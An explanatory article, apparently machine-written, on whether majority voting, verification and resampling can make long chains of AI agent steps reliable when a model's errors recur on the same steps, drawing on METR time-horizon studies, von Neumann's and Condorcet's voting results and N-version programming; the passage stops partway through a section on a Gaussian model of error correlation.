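# Can Redundancy and Voting Make Long AI Agent Chains Reliable When Model Errors Are Correlated?

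## Why small error rates ruin long chains

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task through a series of actions. In each step, the model receives the task and a record of everything done so far, and produces the next action, such as a search query, an edit to a file, or a command to run. The surrounding software then executes that action and adds the result to the record. When each step uses the results of earlier ones, the steps form a chain, and an early error can spoil everything that follows.

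Engineers have long used redundancy to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Several copies do the same job, and the system acts on the majority answer. In theory, this can make the error rate as low as one likes, provided that the copies fail independently, meaning that one copy's failure gives no information about whether another will fail at the same point. But copies of a single language model share the same training and parameters, and they often fail on the same steps. How reliable a long chain can become therefore depends on how much of their error the copies share.

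Copies of one model can disagree only because their text is generated partly at random. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a score z for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. If two candidates have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of 94% and 6% at 0.5, and 67% and 33% at 2. At temperature zero the software always takes the top candidate, so repeated runs give nearly the same text and a second copy adds almost nothing. At higher temperatures the same prompt can produce different answers, and each complete answer is called a sample.

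Four remedies rely on sampling the model more than once. In voting, the model answers the same step several times, and the most frequent answer wins. Verification checks an answer before the agent uses it. A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects a proposed answer, such as a test, a proof checker, a program or another model. Resampling means drawing a new answer, usually because a verifier rejected the last one. Rollback handles errors discovered late. The agent saves a state that has passed its checks, called a checkpoint, and returns to it when a later check fails.

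### The compounding formula

Let e be the per-step error rate, the probability that one step is wrong given that everything before it was right. The first step is right with probability 1 − e. If it was right, the second is right with probability 1 − e as well, so both are right with probability (1 − e)². After n steps the chance that nothing has gone wrong is

(1 − e)ⁿ

The steps do not have to be independent for the formula to hold, because e is already conditional on the earlier steps. But e must be the same at every step, and the formula gives the success rate of the whole chain only if any single error makes the chain fail.

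If errors are independent, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 100 steps without error about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. With an error rate of e per step, the chance of completing n steps without error is (1 − e)^n. For small e, this is very close to exp(−en), where en is the expected number of errors. A chain with one expected error therefore succeeds about 37% of the time, whatever its length. To succeed 90% of the time, it must have only about 0.1 expected errors. Over 1,000 steps, that means an error rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 per step. Over a million steps, about the number of moves needed to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks, it means roughly 1 in 10 million.

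| Per-step error rate | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.999% | 99.99% | 90% |

Small gains in step accuracy can also make much longer chains feasible. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate that a chain with step accuracy p can run for about ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its success rate drops to s. The success rate falls to 50% after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy, and after about 693 steps at 99.9%. That gain of 0.9 percentage points would barely show on a test of single questions, but it makes the feasible chain ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. They offer the formula as an illustration.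 It assumes constant step accuracy, but in their experiments the error rate rises as a model's earlier mistakes accumulate in its context.

### How long current agents last

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, defines the 50% time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. Agents usually work several times faster than the experts, so the horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long an agent runs. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR also requires each task to be a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split up, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task is therefore much closer to a chain than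 to a collection of small jobs.

In March 2025 the best model's time horizon was about an hour. A year later the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours with a wide margin of error, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Newer models are harder to measure, and METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) also describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

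Much useful work requires a success rate above 50%, so it matters how much the horizon shrinks as the required rate rises. Toby Ord gives the simplest answer in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He treats each minute a human would spend on the task as a step with the same chance of ending the attempt. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

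Under this model, the horizon for a success rate p is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(p)/ln(0.5). This factor is 0.32 for 80% success and 0.0145 for 99%, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has a horizon of a little under 4 hours at 80% and about 10 minutes at 99%. Ord's rationale is that a long task contains many subtasks, and the agent has to get through all of them but is not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

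The alternative to redundancy is to wait for better AI systems, and the model also gives an estimate of that wait. The 50% horizon is about six doublings longer than the 99% horizon. At the seven-month doubling time that Ord used, AI systems would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length nearly four years after they reached 50%. A shorter doubling time would reduce the delay in proportion, as long as all the horizons grow at the same rate.

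### Tests of the constant rate

In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the probability of success on a task of length t is exp(−(λt)ᵏ). The failure rate per minute is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6; the estimate for humans was about 0.37. Agents therefore do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

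With k at 0.6, a 12-hour horizon at 50% success shrinks to about 37 seconds at 99%, compared with 10 minutes under a constant rate. The 37-second estimate is uncertain because it depends on the choice of curve. METR's log-logistic curve fits the same data slightly better than the Weibull, and according to Ord, the two curves' 99% horizons differ by a factor of twenty. METR does not publish 99% horizons, saying that measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

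Long chains are unreliable partly because models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. In a chain of easy steps, these failures are the main concern. In its note on modelling assumptions, METR tested their effect on its estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 by counting every task under 15 minutes as a success and refitting its usual curve. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to fit the occasional failures on easy tasks.

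Task difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rises much as METR supposed. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore far easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 10 minutes that Ord's model gives for 99% success fall in the range where difficulty is nearly flat, so a tiny change in the required success rate changes the horizon a lot.

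Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, directly tested how performance changes as tasks get longer. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks, three times under each of two agent designs, for a total of 23,392 episodes. The tasks covered software engineering, web research and document processing, and were grouped into four classes by how long they would take a human, from under five minutes to over two hours. The score was the weighted share of subtasks done correctly. From the shortest tasks to the longest, it fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

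No constant error rate per human minute explains both results. The longest tasks took people at least 24 times as long as the shortest, so with a constant rate, the long-task score should be about the short-task score raised to the 24th power. That would reduce 0.90 to 0.08 and 0.74 to less than 0.001. Partial credit makes this comparison rough, but it cannot explain so large a gap. A more likely explanation is that human time does not measure how many steps an agent needs. Khanal and colleagues estimated the number of tool calls separately and found that it can diverge a good deal from human time. For example, reconciling five interlinked specifications takes a person a long time, but an agent may need only a few calls to read them.

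The models' rankings also shifted by several places between medium and very long tasks. If each model had a constant error rate, the rankings would stay the same, because a model with a lower rate would do better at every length.

### Why real chains depart from the formula

Some errors get repaired. METR's note cites research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks between once in 100 and once in 200 attempts. Even at the lower rate, a person would have less than a 1% chance of getting through a thousand trivial steps without a slip. People still finish work of that length, presumably because they notice and correct most slips. Ord's comparison of humans and agents also supports this idea. The people in METR's study succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks (Ord's text gives 6.25%, which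 is the figure for six hours), but they succeeded on more than 20%. Better recovery from errors is one possible explanation. Another, which Ord offers, is that the human curve mixes people of different ability, and a mixture of fast and slow decays always falls more slowly in the long run than a single decay.

Some errors do no harm. A clumsy search query, for example, may still return the right page. If each step has an error rate of e, and a share r of errors is either repaired or harmless, the chance that a step causes the chain to fail is e(1 − r). With a 1% error rate and nine in ten errors repaired or harmless, a 100-step chain succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 37%.

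Absorption can also fail badly. Khanal and colleagues looked for what they call meltdowns, in which an agent starts repeating the same tool calls or contradicting what it has already observed. The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%, which the researchers attribute to those models' more ambitious strategies. Giving the agents a memory did not improve long-task scores for any of the ten models.

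Some steps are harder than others, so their error rates differ. The chain's probability of success is then the product of the separate (1 − e) terms, which depends mainly on the sum of the error rates. For example, a chain with 999 steps at an error rate of 1 in 100,000 and one step at 10% succeeds 89% of the time, and perfecting all 999 easy steps would raise that by only one percentage point. Differences in difficulty between tasks can also make the failure rate appear to fall over time, as Ord pointed out in 2025, because the hard tasks fail early and those still running are the easy ones.

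### Which errors repetition removes

This last departure matters most for redundancy because it determines whether a second attempt helps. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR launches six runs per task. If each run had been a fair coin toss, all six would have failed on only about one task in 64.

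Repeated runs can help with the third of tasks that had mixed results. For the third that always failed, more runs of the same kind will mostly produce more failures. But six runs are too few to show that a task is hopeless, since a task with a 5% chance of success fails six times in a row about 74% of the time. A verifier that recognises a right answer would find one for such a task after about twenty attempts on average, while a vote would probably select a wrong answer instead.

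Khanal and colleagues cite a similar pattern from τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 61% of retail tasks on a single try but only 25% on all of eight tries. If the tries were independent, all eight would succeed only 2% of the time. The successes were concentrated in some tasks and the failures in others. Such errors are correlated, meaning that they fall on the same steps in different samples more often than chance predicts.

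An average error rate doesn't show whether a model's errors vary between samples or recur every time. For example, two agents could each be wrong on 1% of steps. The first has a 1% chance of error each time it samples any step. The second always gets 99% of possible steps right and always gives the same wrong answer on the other 1%. With one sample per step, both complete about 37% of randomly drawn 100-step chains, so their completion rates don't distinguish them. Repeating each step and voting removes nearly all of the first agent's errors but none of the second's. Real models fall somewhere between the two, so the benefit of voting depends on how much of their per-step error changes from one sample to the next and how much recurs every time.

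## How voting removes independent errors

John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out when a machine made of faulty parts can still give right answers. His basic idea was to give the same input to several identical machines, three in the simplest case, and accept the result that most of them produce. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed the three-machine arrangement for digital computers, with modules that could be whole computers or parts as small as an adder. In an AI agent, the counterpart of a module is one sampled answer to a step, which counts as one vote.

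### Von Neumann's majority calculation

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, and that each of three copies gets it wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Exactly two copies are wrong with probability 3e²(1 − e), because there are three ways to choose the copy that is right. All three are wrong with probability e³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

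The part that takes the majority can also fail. Let v be the probability that this voter puts out the opposite of the majority answer. The final output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the voter works, or if the majority is right and the voter fails. Adding the two cases gives the new error rate:

v + (1 − 2v)(3e² − 2e³)

If each copy is wrong 10% of the time and each voter fails 1% of the time, one vote among three copies cuts the error rate to 3.7%. Voting again on three of these results cuts it to 1.4%, and further rounds bring it down to about 1.03%. The error rate can't go below 1% because the last voter still fails that often.

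To find where the error settles, set the new error rate equal to the old one. One solution is always e = 1/2, since a vote among coin tosses is another coin toss. Dividing that solution out leaves a quadratic equation:

(1 − 2v)e² − (1 − 2v)e + v = 0

Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, derives von Neumann's threshold from the discriminant of this equation. The equation has two distinct real solutions only if (1 − 2v)² is greater than 4v(1 − 2v), which requires v to be below 1/6. In that case, repeated voting brings any starting error of less than one half to the smaller solution, which is roughly v + 3v². If v is 1/6 or more, repeated voting drives the error towards one half, until the output no longer depends on the input.

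Using more copies per vote raises the failure rate that is tolerable in the voter itself. By Sun's formula, a five-input voter can help if it fails less than about 23% of the time, and a nine-input voter can help if it fails less than about 30%. The output still can't be more reliable than the voter.

Von Neumann's proof for machines in general requires much more reliable components. In most machines, many components combine different signals instead of three copies of one signal, and errors add up there. With his construction, voting can remove this extra error only if each component fails less than 0.73% of the time. Each added layer of computation also roughly triples the number of components, so a machine 20 layers deep needs a few billion. Von Neumann called the procedure impractical and went on to a different design, in which bundles of many wires carry each signal.

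The tripling is needed because voters can fail. If one voter fed all three copies in the next layer, its failure would make all three wrong. Each copy therefore needs its own voter, and each voter needs its own three copies of everything that came before.

### Why an agent's voter is nearly perfect

In an agent system, ordinary code can count identical answers with practically no mistakes. With v at zero, the new error rate is 3e² − 2e³, which is lower than e whenever e is below one half, so the threshold of 1/6 no longer matters. The agent also doesn't need a separate history for each copy. It can pass the winning answer to every sample of the next step, so three votes per step take three times as many model calls as one, however long the chain is.

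Voting works for answers that code can compare, such as numbers or moves in a game. But two summaries or database queries can mean the same thing in different words. If a language model has to judge whether they match, it can make mistakes. If those mistakes make one step in 1,000 fail, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds at most about 37% of the time, however many votes the agent takes at each step.

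### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the first jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jury Theorems* explains that it applies to a majority vote between two options and assumes that voters are competent and independent. Competent here means that each voter is right more than half the time. Under those assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches one.

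If voters err independently and each is right 90% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 2.8% of the time, five 0.86%, seven 0.27% and nine 0.09%. Each extra pair of voters cuts the error rate by about two thirds. But voting increases the error rate when each voter is right less than half the time. At 40% accuracy, a single voter is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of three 65% and five 68%.

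Five votes per step are far too few for a long chain. They leave a 0.86% error rate per step, so a 1,000-step chain succeeds about once in 5,500 attempts. A 90% chance of success requires a per-step error rate of about 1 in 10,000, which takes 13 votes per step. A million-step chain needs 27 votes per step for the same chance of success.

### Why the right answer can win with less than half the votes

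Condorcet's 50% threshold applies when there are only two options. Language models usually have many possible answers, and their wrong answers may be scattered. Under plurality voting, where the most frequent answer wins, the right answer only has to be more likely than each individual wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. It is wrong more often than right, but with enough votes the right answer will almost certainly be the most common.

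The number of votes required depends on the gap g between the probability of the right answer and that of its strongest rival. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a bound for M possible answers and m independent votes. The probability that plurality picks a wrong answer is at most

(M − 1) exp(−mg²/2)

In the example, g is 0.3 and M is 7, so 200 votes leave an error of less than 0.1%. The bound is conservative, so fewer votes would be enough. The error falls exponentially with the number of votes as long as g is positive.

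Whether voting helps therefore depends on how a model's errors are distributed as well as on its accuracy. Voting improves on a model that is right 40% of the time if its wrong answers are scattered, but does worse than one that is right 45% of the time if that model gives the same wrong answer the other 55% of the time.

Voting can also pick a wrong answer if the code counts only exact matches. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time but splits its right answers evenly among three wordings, while one wrong answer always appears in the same words and takes 30%. Each right wording has only 20%, so the wrong answer wins. A fixed answer format prevents this kind of split.

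### Stopping once an answer is far enough ahead

A fixed number of votes wastes effort on easy steps. If the first seven of 13 votes agree, the other six can't change the result. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a rule called first-to-ahead-by-k on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The agent keeps sampling until one answer has k more votes than any other.

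To calculate the error, Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. The right answer's lead starts at zero. Each vote is right with probability p, which raises the lead by one, or wrong with probability 1 − p, which lowers it by one. Sampling stops when the lead reaches k or −k. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet one coin at a time until one of them is broke.

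A symmetry argument gives the answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains j wrong votes, it must contain j + k right ones, so its probability is pʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʲ. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability pʲ(1 − p)ʲ⁺ᵏ. The winning sequence is more likely than its mirror image by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ, whatever j is. Every sequence has exactly one mirror image, so the overall odds in favour of the right answer are also (p/(1 − p))ᵏ, and the error rate is

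1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ)

When each vote has a 90% chance of being right, its odds of being right, p/(1 − p), are 9 to 1. Raising the required lead by one vote multiplies the odds of a correct result by 9, so a required lead of three votes reduces the error rate to 0.14%.

Each vote adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 to the right answer's lead on average. The right answer nearly always wins, so a step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average to reach a lead of k. For a lead of three at 90% accuracy, that is just under four votes. Taking a majority of seven votes every time uses nearly twice as many votes and has about twice the error rate.

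When p is known, first-to-ahead-by-k is a case of the sequential probability ratio test, which collects observations until the evidence for one hypothesis over another passes a set limit. Meyerson and colleagues chose this voting rule because the test needs the fewest observations on average for given error rates.

The symmetry argument also works with several rivals. Suppose each vote goes to the right answer with probability a and to a particular rival with probability b. Swapping the votes for these two answers, while leaving all other votes alone, shows that the rival's chance of winning is at most (b/a)ᵏ times that of the right answer. In the example with 40% for the right answer and 10% for each of six wrong ones, the odds of a wrong result are at most 6/4ᵏ. A lead of eight is then enough for a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps, and requires at least 27 votes per step on average.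 A model that is wrong on most of its samples could therefore complete the chain if its errors were scattered like this at every step.

### How the cost grows with the length of the chain

Suppose that a chain has n steps, and that the agent may fail with probability d. The error rate at each step must then be about d/n. Since the error falls by a factor of p/(1 − p) with each extra vote of lead, the required lead is approximately

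k ≈ ln(n/d) / ln(p/(1 − p))

rounded up to a whole number. So k grows with the logarithm of the chain's length.

At 90% accuracy and a 90% target for the whole chain, 1,000 steps need k = 5. A lead of four gives an error rate of 1 in 6,562 per step and a success rate of 86% for the chain, just short of the target. A lead of five lowers the error rate to 1 in 59,050 and raises the success rate to 98%. A million steps need k = 8, which also gives a success rate of about 98%.

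Each step takes an average of 6.25 votes in a 1,000-step chain and 10 votes in a million-step chain. The million-step chain therefore needs 1,600 times as many model calls for 1,000 times as many steps. A fixed majority vote would need 13 votes per step for the shorter chain and 27 for the longer one to reach the target, more than twice as many. The agent can draw several votes at once, so the running time doesn't have to grow as fast as the number of calls.

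Accuracy affects the number of votes needed much more than chain length does. The table shows the lead an answer needs to win and the average number of votes per step for a 90% chance of completing the chain, assuming all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer.

| Accuracy of one vote | Lead, 1,000 steps | Votes per step | Lead, 1,000,000 steps | Votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
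| 90% | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 70% | 11 | 28 | 19 | 48 |
| 60% | 23 | 115 | 40 | 200 |
| 51% | 229 | 11,450 | 402 | 20,100 |

Lengthening a chain from 1,000 steps to a million at most about doubles the number of votes needed per step, while lowering the accuracy of each vote from 90% to 60% multiplies it by about 20. In theory any accuracy above one half is enough, but close to one half the number of votes needed becomes impractically large.

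### The fewest votes that can suffice

A better way of counting votes could not improve much on these numbers. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) proved upper and lower bounds on the number of model calls a chain needs when the agent gets no feedback on whether its answers are correct. The bounds depend on the same three quantities: the number of steps n, the allowed failure probability d for the whole chain, and the gap g between the right answer and the most likely wrong one.

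The upper bound comes from plurality voting with a fixed number of votes. If at most A wrong answers are possible at each step, plurality errs with probability at most A exp(−mg²/2) after m votes. Setting this equal to d/n and solving for m gives

m = (2/g²) ln(An/d)

The failure probabilities of the n steps then add up to at most d, so about 2n ln(An/d)/g² calls are always enough.

For the lower bound, Zhao and colleagues constructed a task that gives the agent as little help as possible. The agent walks down a tree where every junction has two branches, one of which is randomly chosen to be right. Each model call names the right branch with probability (1 + g)/2 and otherwise names the wrong one. The junctions after a wrong turn look exactly like those on the right path, so nothing later reveals the mistake.

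Choosing a branch is then the same problem as deciding which way a coin is biased by tossing it. When g is small, each toss carries little evidence, in proportion to g². Zhao and colleagues show that if an agent takes a votes on average at a junction, it chooses wrongly with probability at least ¼ exp(−3g²a). To keep the total over n junctions within the allowed failure probability, the average number of calls must be at least

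n ln(n/(8d)) / (4g²)

The result holds for gaps up to 1/2 and failure probabilities up to 1/4. It covers every method that samples only at the current step and never revises an earlier step, including methods that decide as they go how many votes to take. For a fixed number of possible wrong answers, both bounds grow as n ln(n/d)/g², so they differ only by a constant factor.

At 60% accuracy with one rival answer, the gap g is 0.2. For n = 1,000 steps and an allowed failure rate d of 10%, the lower bound is about 45 votes per step. First-to-ahead-by-k voting needs about 115, and plurality voting is guaranteed to meet the target with about 460. When the gap is small, first-to-ahead-by-k needs about ln(n/d)/(2g²) votes per step, which is about twice the lower bound on very long chains. A better voting rule could therefore save at most about half of the calls on such chains, whereas halving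 the gap makes every method need about four times as many votes.

An agent can do better only with information that this task does not provide. On a real task, a wrong step may cause a visible problem later, so the agent can go back, or a test may reject a wrong answer immediately. Zhao and colleagues show that a perfect check at every step removes the logarithmic factor.

### Where the derivations rely on independence

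Von Neumann's calculation assumes that errors are independent, so two errors that each have probability e occur together with probability e². Without that assumption, his bound on the output error is v + 3e, which is larger than the input error e. To keep errors independent, he tripled the whole earlier machine. In his later design, some wires are copies of a single wire and always carry the same signal, so he scrambled each bundle to keep those copies from meeting again at the same voter.

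Condorcet's percentages and the expression pʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʲ in the gambler's ruin argument also assume independent votes, because both come from multiplying the votes' separate probabilities. The bound on plurality errors used by Aksu and by Zhao and colleagues makes the same assumption. In the lower bound, the task is constructed so that repeated calls at one junction are independent tosses of the same coin. Only the move from single steps to the whole chain does not require independence, because the per-step error rate is already conditional on the earlier steps.

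A language model's votes on a single step can be independent if the software sends the same prompt each time and makes a fresh random draw. The formulas then hold for that step, with that step's own value of p. They can give wrong results when a calculation uses one average accuracy for every step, as the examples with p = 0.9 do. Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of modular arithmetic and found that the rate of wrong samples varied sharply from one point in a chain to another, so a single error rate did not fit the data. On a step where the model prefers one wrong answer to the right one, p/(1 − p) is below one if those are the only two answers. Increasing the required lead then makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

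## What shared errors do to a vote

Suppose model A has a 1% chance of error on every step, while model B is always wrong on 1% of steps and always right on the rest. A majority vote of three cuts A's error rate to 0.03%, and a vote of five cuts it to 0.001%, low enough for A to complete a 1,000-step chain 99% of the time. Voting leaves B's error rate at 1% because all of its votes are wrong on the same steps.

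A real model lies somewhere between A and B. To predict how voting will affect it, we need to know how its error rate varies from step to step.

### The difficulty function

Software engineers faced this problem before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system acts on the majority output. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) analyzes what happens when the programs share mistakes. It uses a function θ(x), now usually called the difficulty function, which gives the share of all possible programs that would fail on input x. For a language model, x is a step with its full prompt, and θ(x) is the probability that a fresh sample gets that step wrong.

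Two fresh samples at the same step are both wrong with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all steps, the chance of a joint failure is the mean of θ². The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so

P(both wrong) = ē² + Var(θ)

where ē is the average error rate. The term ē² is the joint failure rate under independence, and the variance is the excess. Model A has no variance, so two of its samples are both wrong 0.01% of the time. Model B has a variance of 0.99%, which brings the joint failure rate to 1%.

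Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that come up tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, even though neither coin affects the other. Similarly, samples from a model can be independent given the prompt and still tend to fail on the same steps. Errors are independent overall only if the failure probability θ is the same on practically every step, and a low average error rate doesn't ensure that.

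*Jury Theorems* describes the same repair for Condorcet's theorem. Votes that correlate through a common cause may be independent once that cause is held fixed, but the theorem then requires voters to be more likely right than wrong given that cause. For a chain, the model must be right more than half the time on each step, rather than on average.

Even where voting still works, variation in input difficulty increases the number of programs needed to reach a given failure rate. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. The average program fails on 1 input in 5,000. Two programs fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A system needs 17 programs to push its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.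 Eckhardt and Lee assumed these difficulty values because they had no measurements. John Knight and Nancy Leveson soon tested the independence assumption by experiment.

### Steps on which the majority is wrong

A step is majority-wrong if some wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Adding votes on such a step makes the error more certain. With two possible answers, a step is majority-wrong when θ is above one half. The error rate with unlimited votes is the share of steps that are majority-wrong, plus half the share where θ is exactly one half.

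Suppose that a share h of steps is majority-wrong, and that such steps turn up at random. With many votes per step, a chain of n steps succeeds only if it contains none of them, so its chance of success can't exceed

(1 − h)ⁿ

If h is 0.1%, a 1,000-step chain can succeed at most 37% of the time. Voting removes the other errors, so h replaces e in the compounding formula. Long chains therefore need h to be as small as e would have to be without voting.

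A small number of votes can be more reliable than a large one, because a wrong answer that is only slightly favoured is more likely to lose a small vote than a large one. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which seven programs are better than any larger number. The same can happen in a chain, for example when a model has a 60% chance of error on 0.1% of steps and a 1% chance on the rest, with one possible wrong answer.

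| Votes per step | Error rate per step | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06% | 0.002% |
| 3 | 0.095% | 39% |
| 5 | 0.069% | 50% |
| 7 | 0.071% | 49% |
| Unlimited | 0.1% | 37% |

Five votes remove nearly all the errors on ordinary steps. Adding more only makes errors more certain on steps that the model gets wrong more than half the time.

The majority can also be wrong when different models vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compares 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions some model had the right answer but the majority did not. Giving weaker models an equal vote may explain part of the gap between the majority and the best model, but the wrong answers also clustered. On average, 87% of the models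 that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

The cap applies to methods that only count answers. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked separately at problems where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, so majority voting scores zero on them. A model that compared the agents' reasoning where they diverged found the right answer to 65% of these problems in a school mathematics set. This method needs information beyond the vote count, and it requires at least one agent to have answered correctly.

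### The effective number of votes

Researchers often summarise shared errors with a single number, the effective number of votes. Score each vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose that the scores of m votes all have the same variance s², and that every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is then

s²(1 + (m − 1)r)/m

The average of M independent votes would have a variance of s²/M. Setting the two equal gives

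M = m/(1 + (m − 1)r)

As m grows, M approaches 1/r. For samples from one model, r is Var(θ)/(ē(1 − ē)), which is 0 for model A and 1 for model B.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the equivalent above about 2.6 independent votes. The relevant difficulty is how hard an item is for models, which can differ from how hard it is for people. Kohli grouped the items by how much the 100 people who labeled each one disagreed, and this explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall against independent voting, or 13.5% with finer groups.

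The effective number measures the variance of the share of wrong votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that even this interpretation holds directly only if all the judges have equal error variances. The effective number does not measure how often the majority is wrong. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of items, about the same as its best member at 71.8%. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judges for e-commerce data was worth about 2.6 votes, only slightly more than Kohli's, but it outperformed every member.

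Two more invented models show that voting can work very differently for models with the same average error rate and correlation. Model C is wrong 40% of the time on 2.5% of steps and never wrong elsewhere. Model D is always wrong on 0.4% of steps and has a 0.6% chance of error on the others. Both have an average error rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.39, so nine votes from either are worth about 2.2 independent votes. But C is right more than half the time on every step, so with enough votes it completes practically every chain. D completes a 1,000-step chain only about 2% of the time, however many votes it gets.

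How often all the votes are wrong together also can't be calculated from the effective number. In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that for three or more models, the error rates and pairwise correlations don't determine the co-failure rate, which is how often all the models fail together.

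Pairwise correlation alone does not determine whether voting reduces errors. Suppose that three models are each wrong on 10% of questions, and that each pair is wrong together on 4%. If all three fail on the same 4%, the majority is wrong 4% of the time, less than half the error rate of a single model. If each pair fails together on a different 4% and all three never fail together, the majority is wrong 12% of the time, which is worse than a single model. In both cases the correlation is one third, and the three votes are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones.

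The correlation also depends on the error rates. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. Both are wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent. They can both be wrong at most 5% of the time, which happens when the weaker model makes every error the stronger one makes, and even then the correlation is only 0.69.

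### The error floor of the Gaussian model

To calculate how far voting can reduce the error, one has to assume something about how difficulty varies. The most common choice is the one-factor Gaussian model, which also has a long history in credit risk. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, apply it to votes with two possible answers. Each vote has a hidden score

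Z = √ρ W + √(1 − ρ) ε

where W and ε are independent random numbers from the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. W is the same for every vote on a step and can be read as the step's difficulty, while ε is new for each vote. The correlation between two votes' hidden scores is ρ, the latent correlation.

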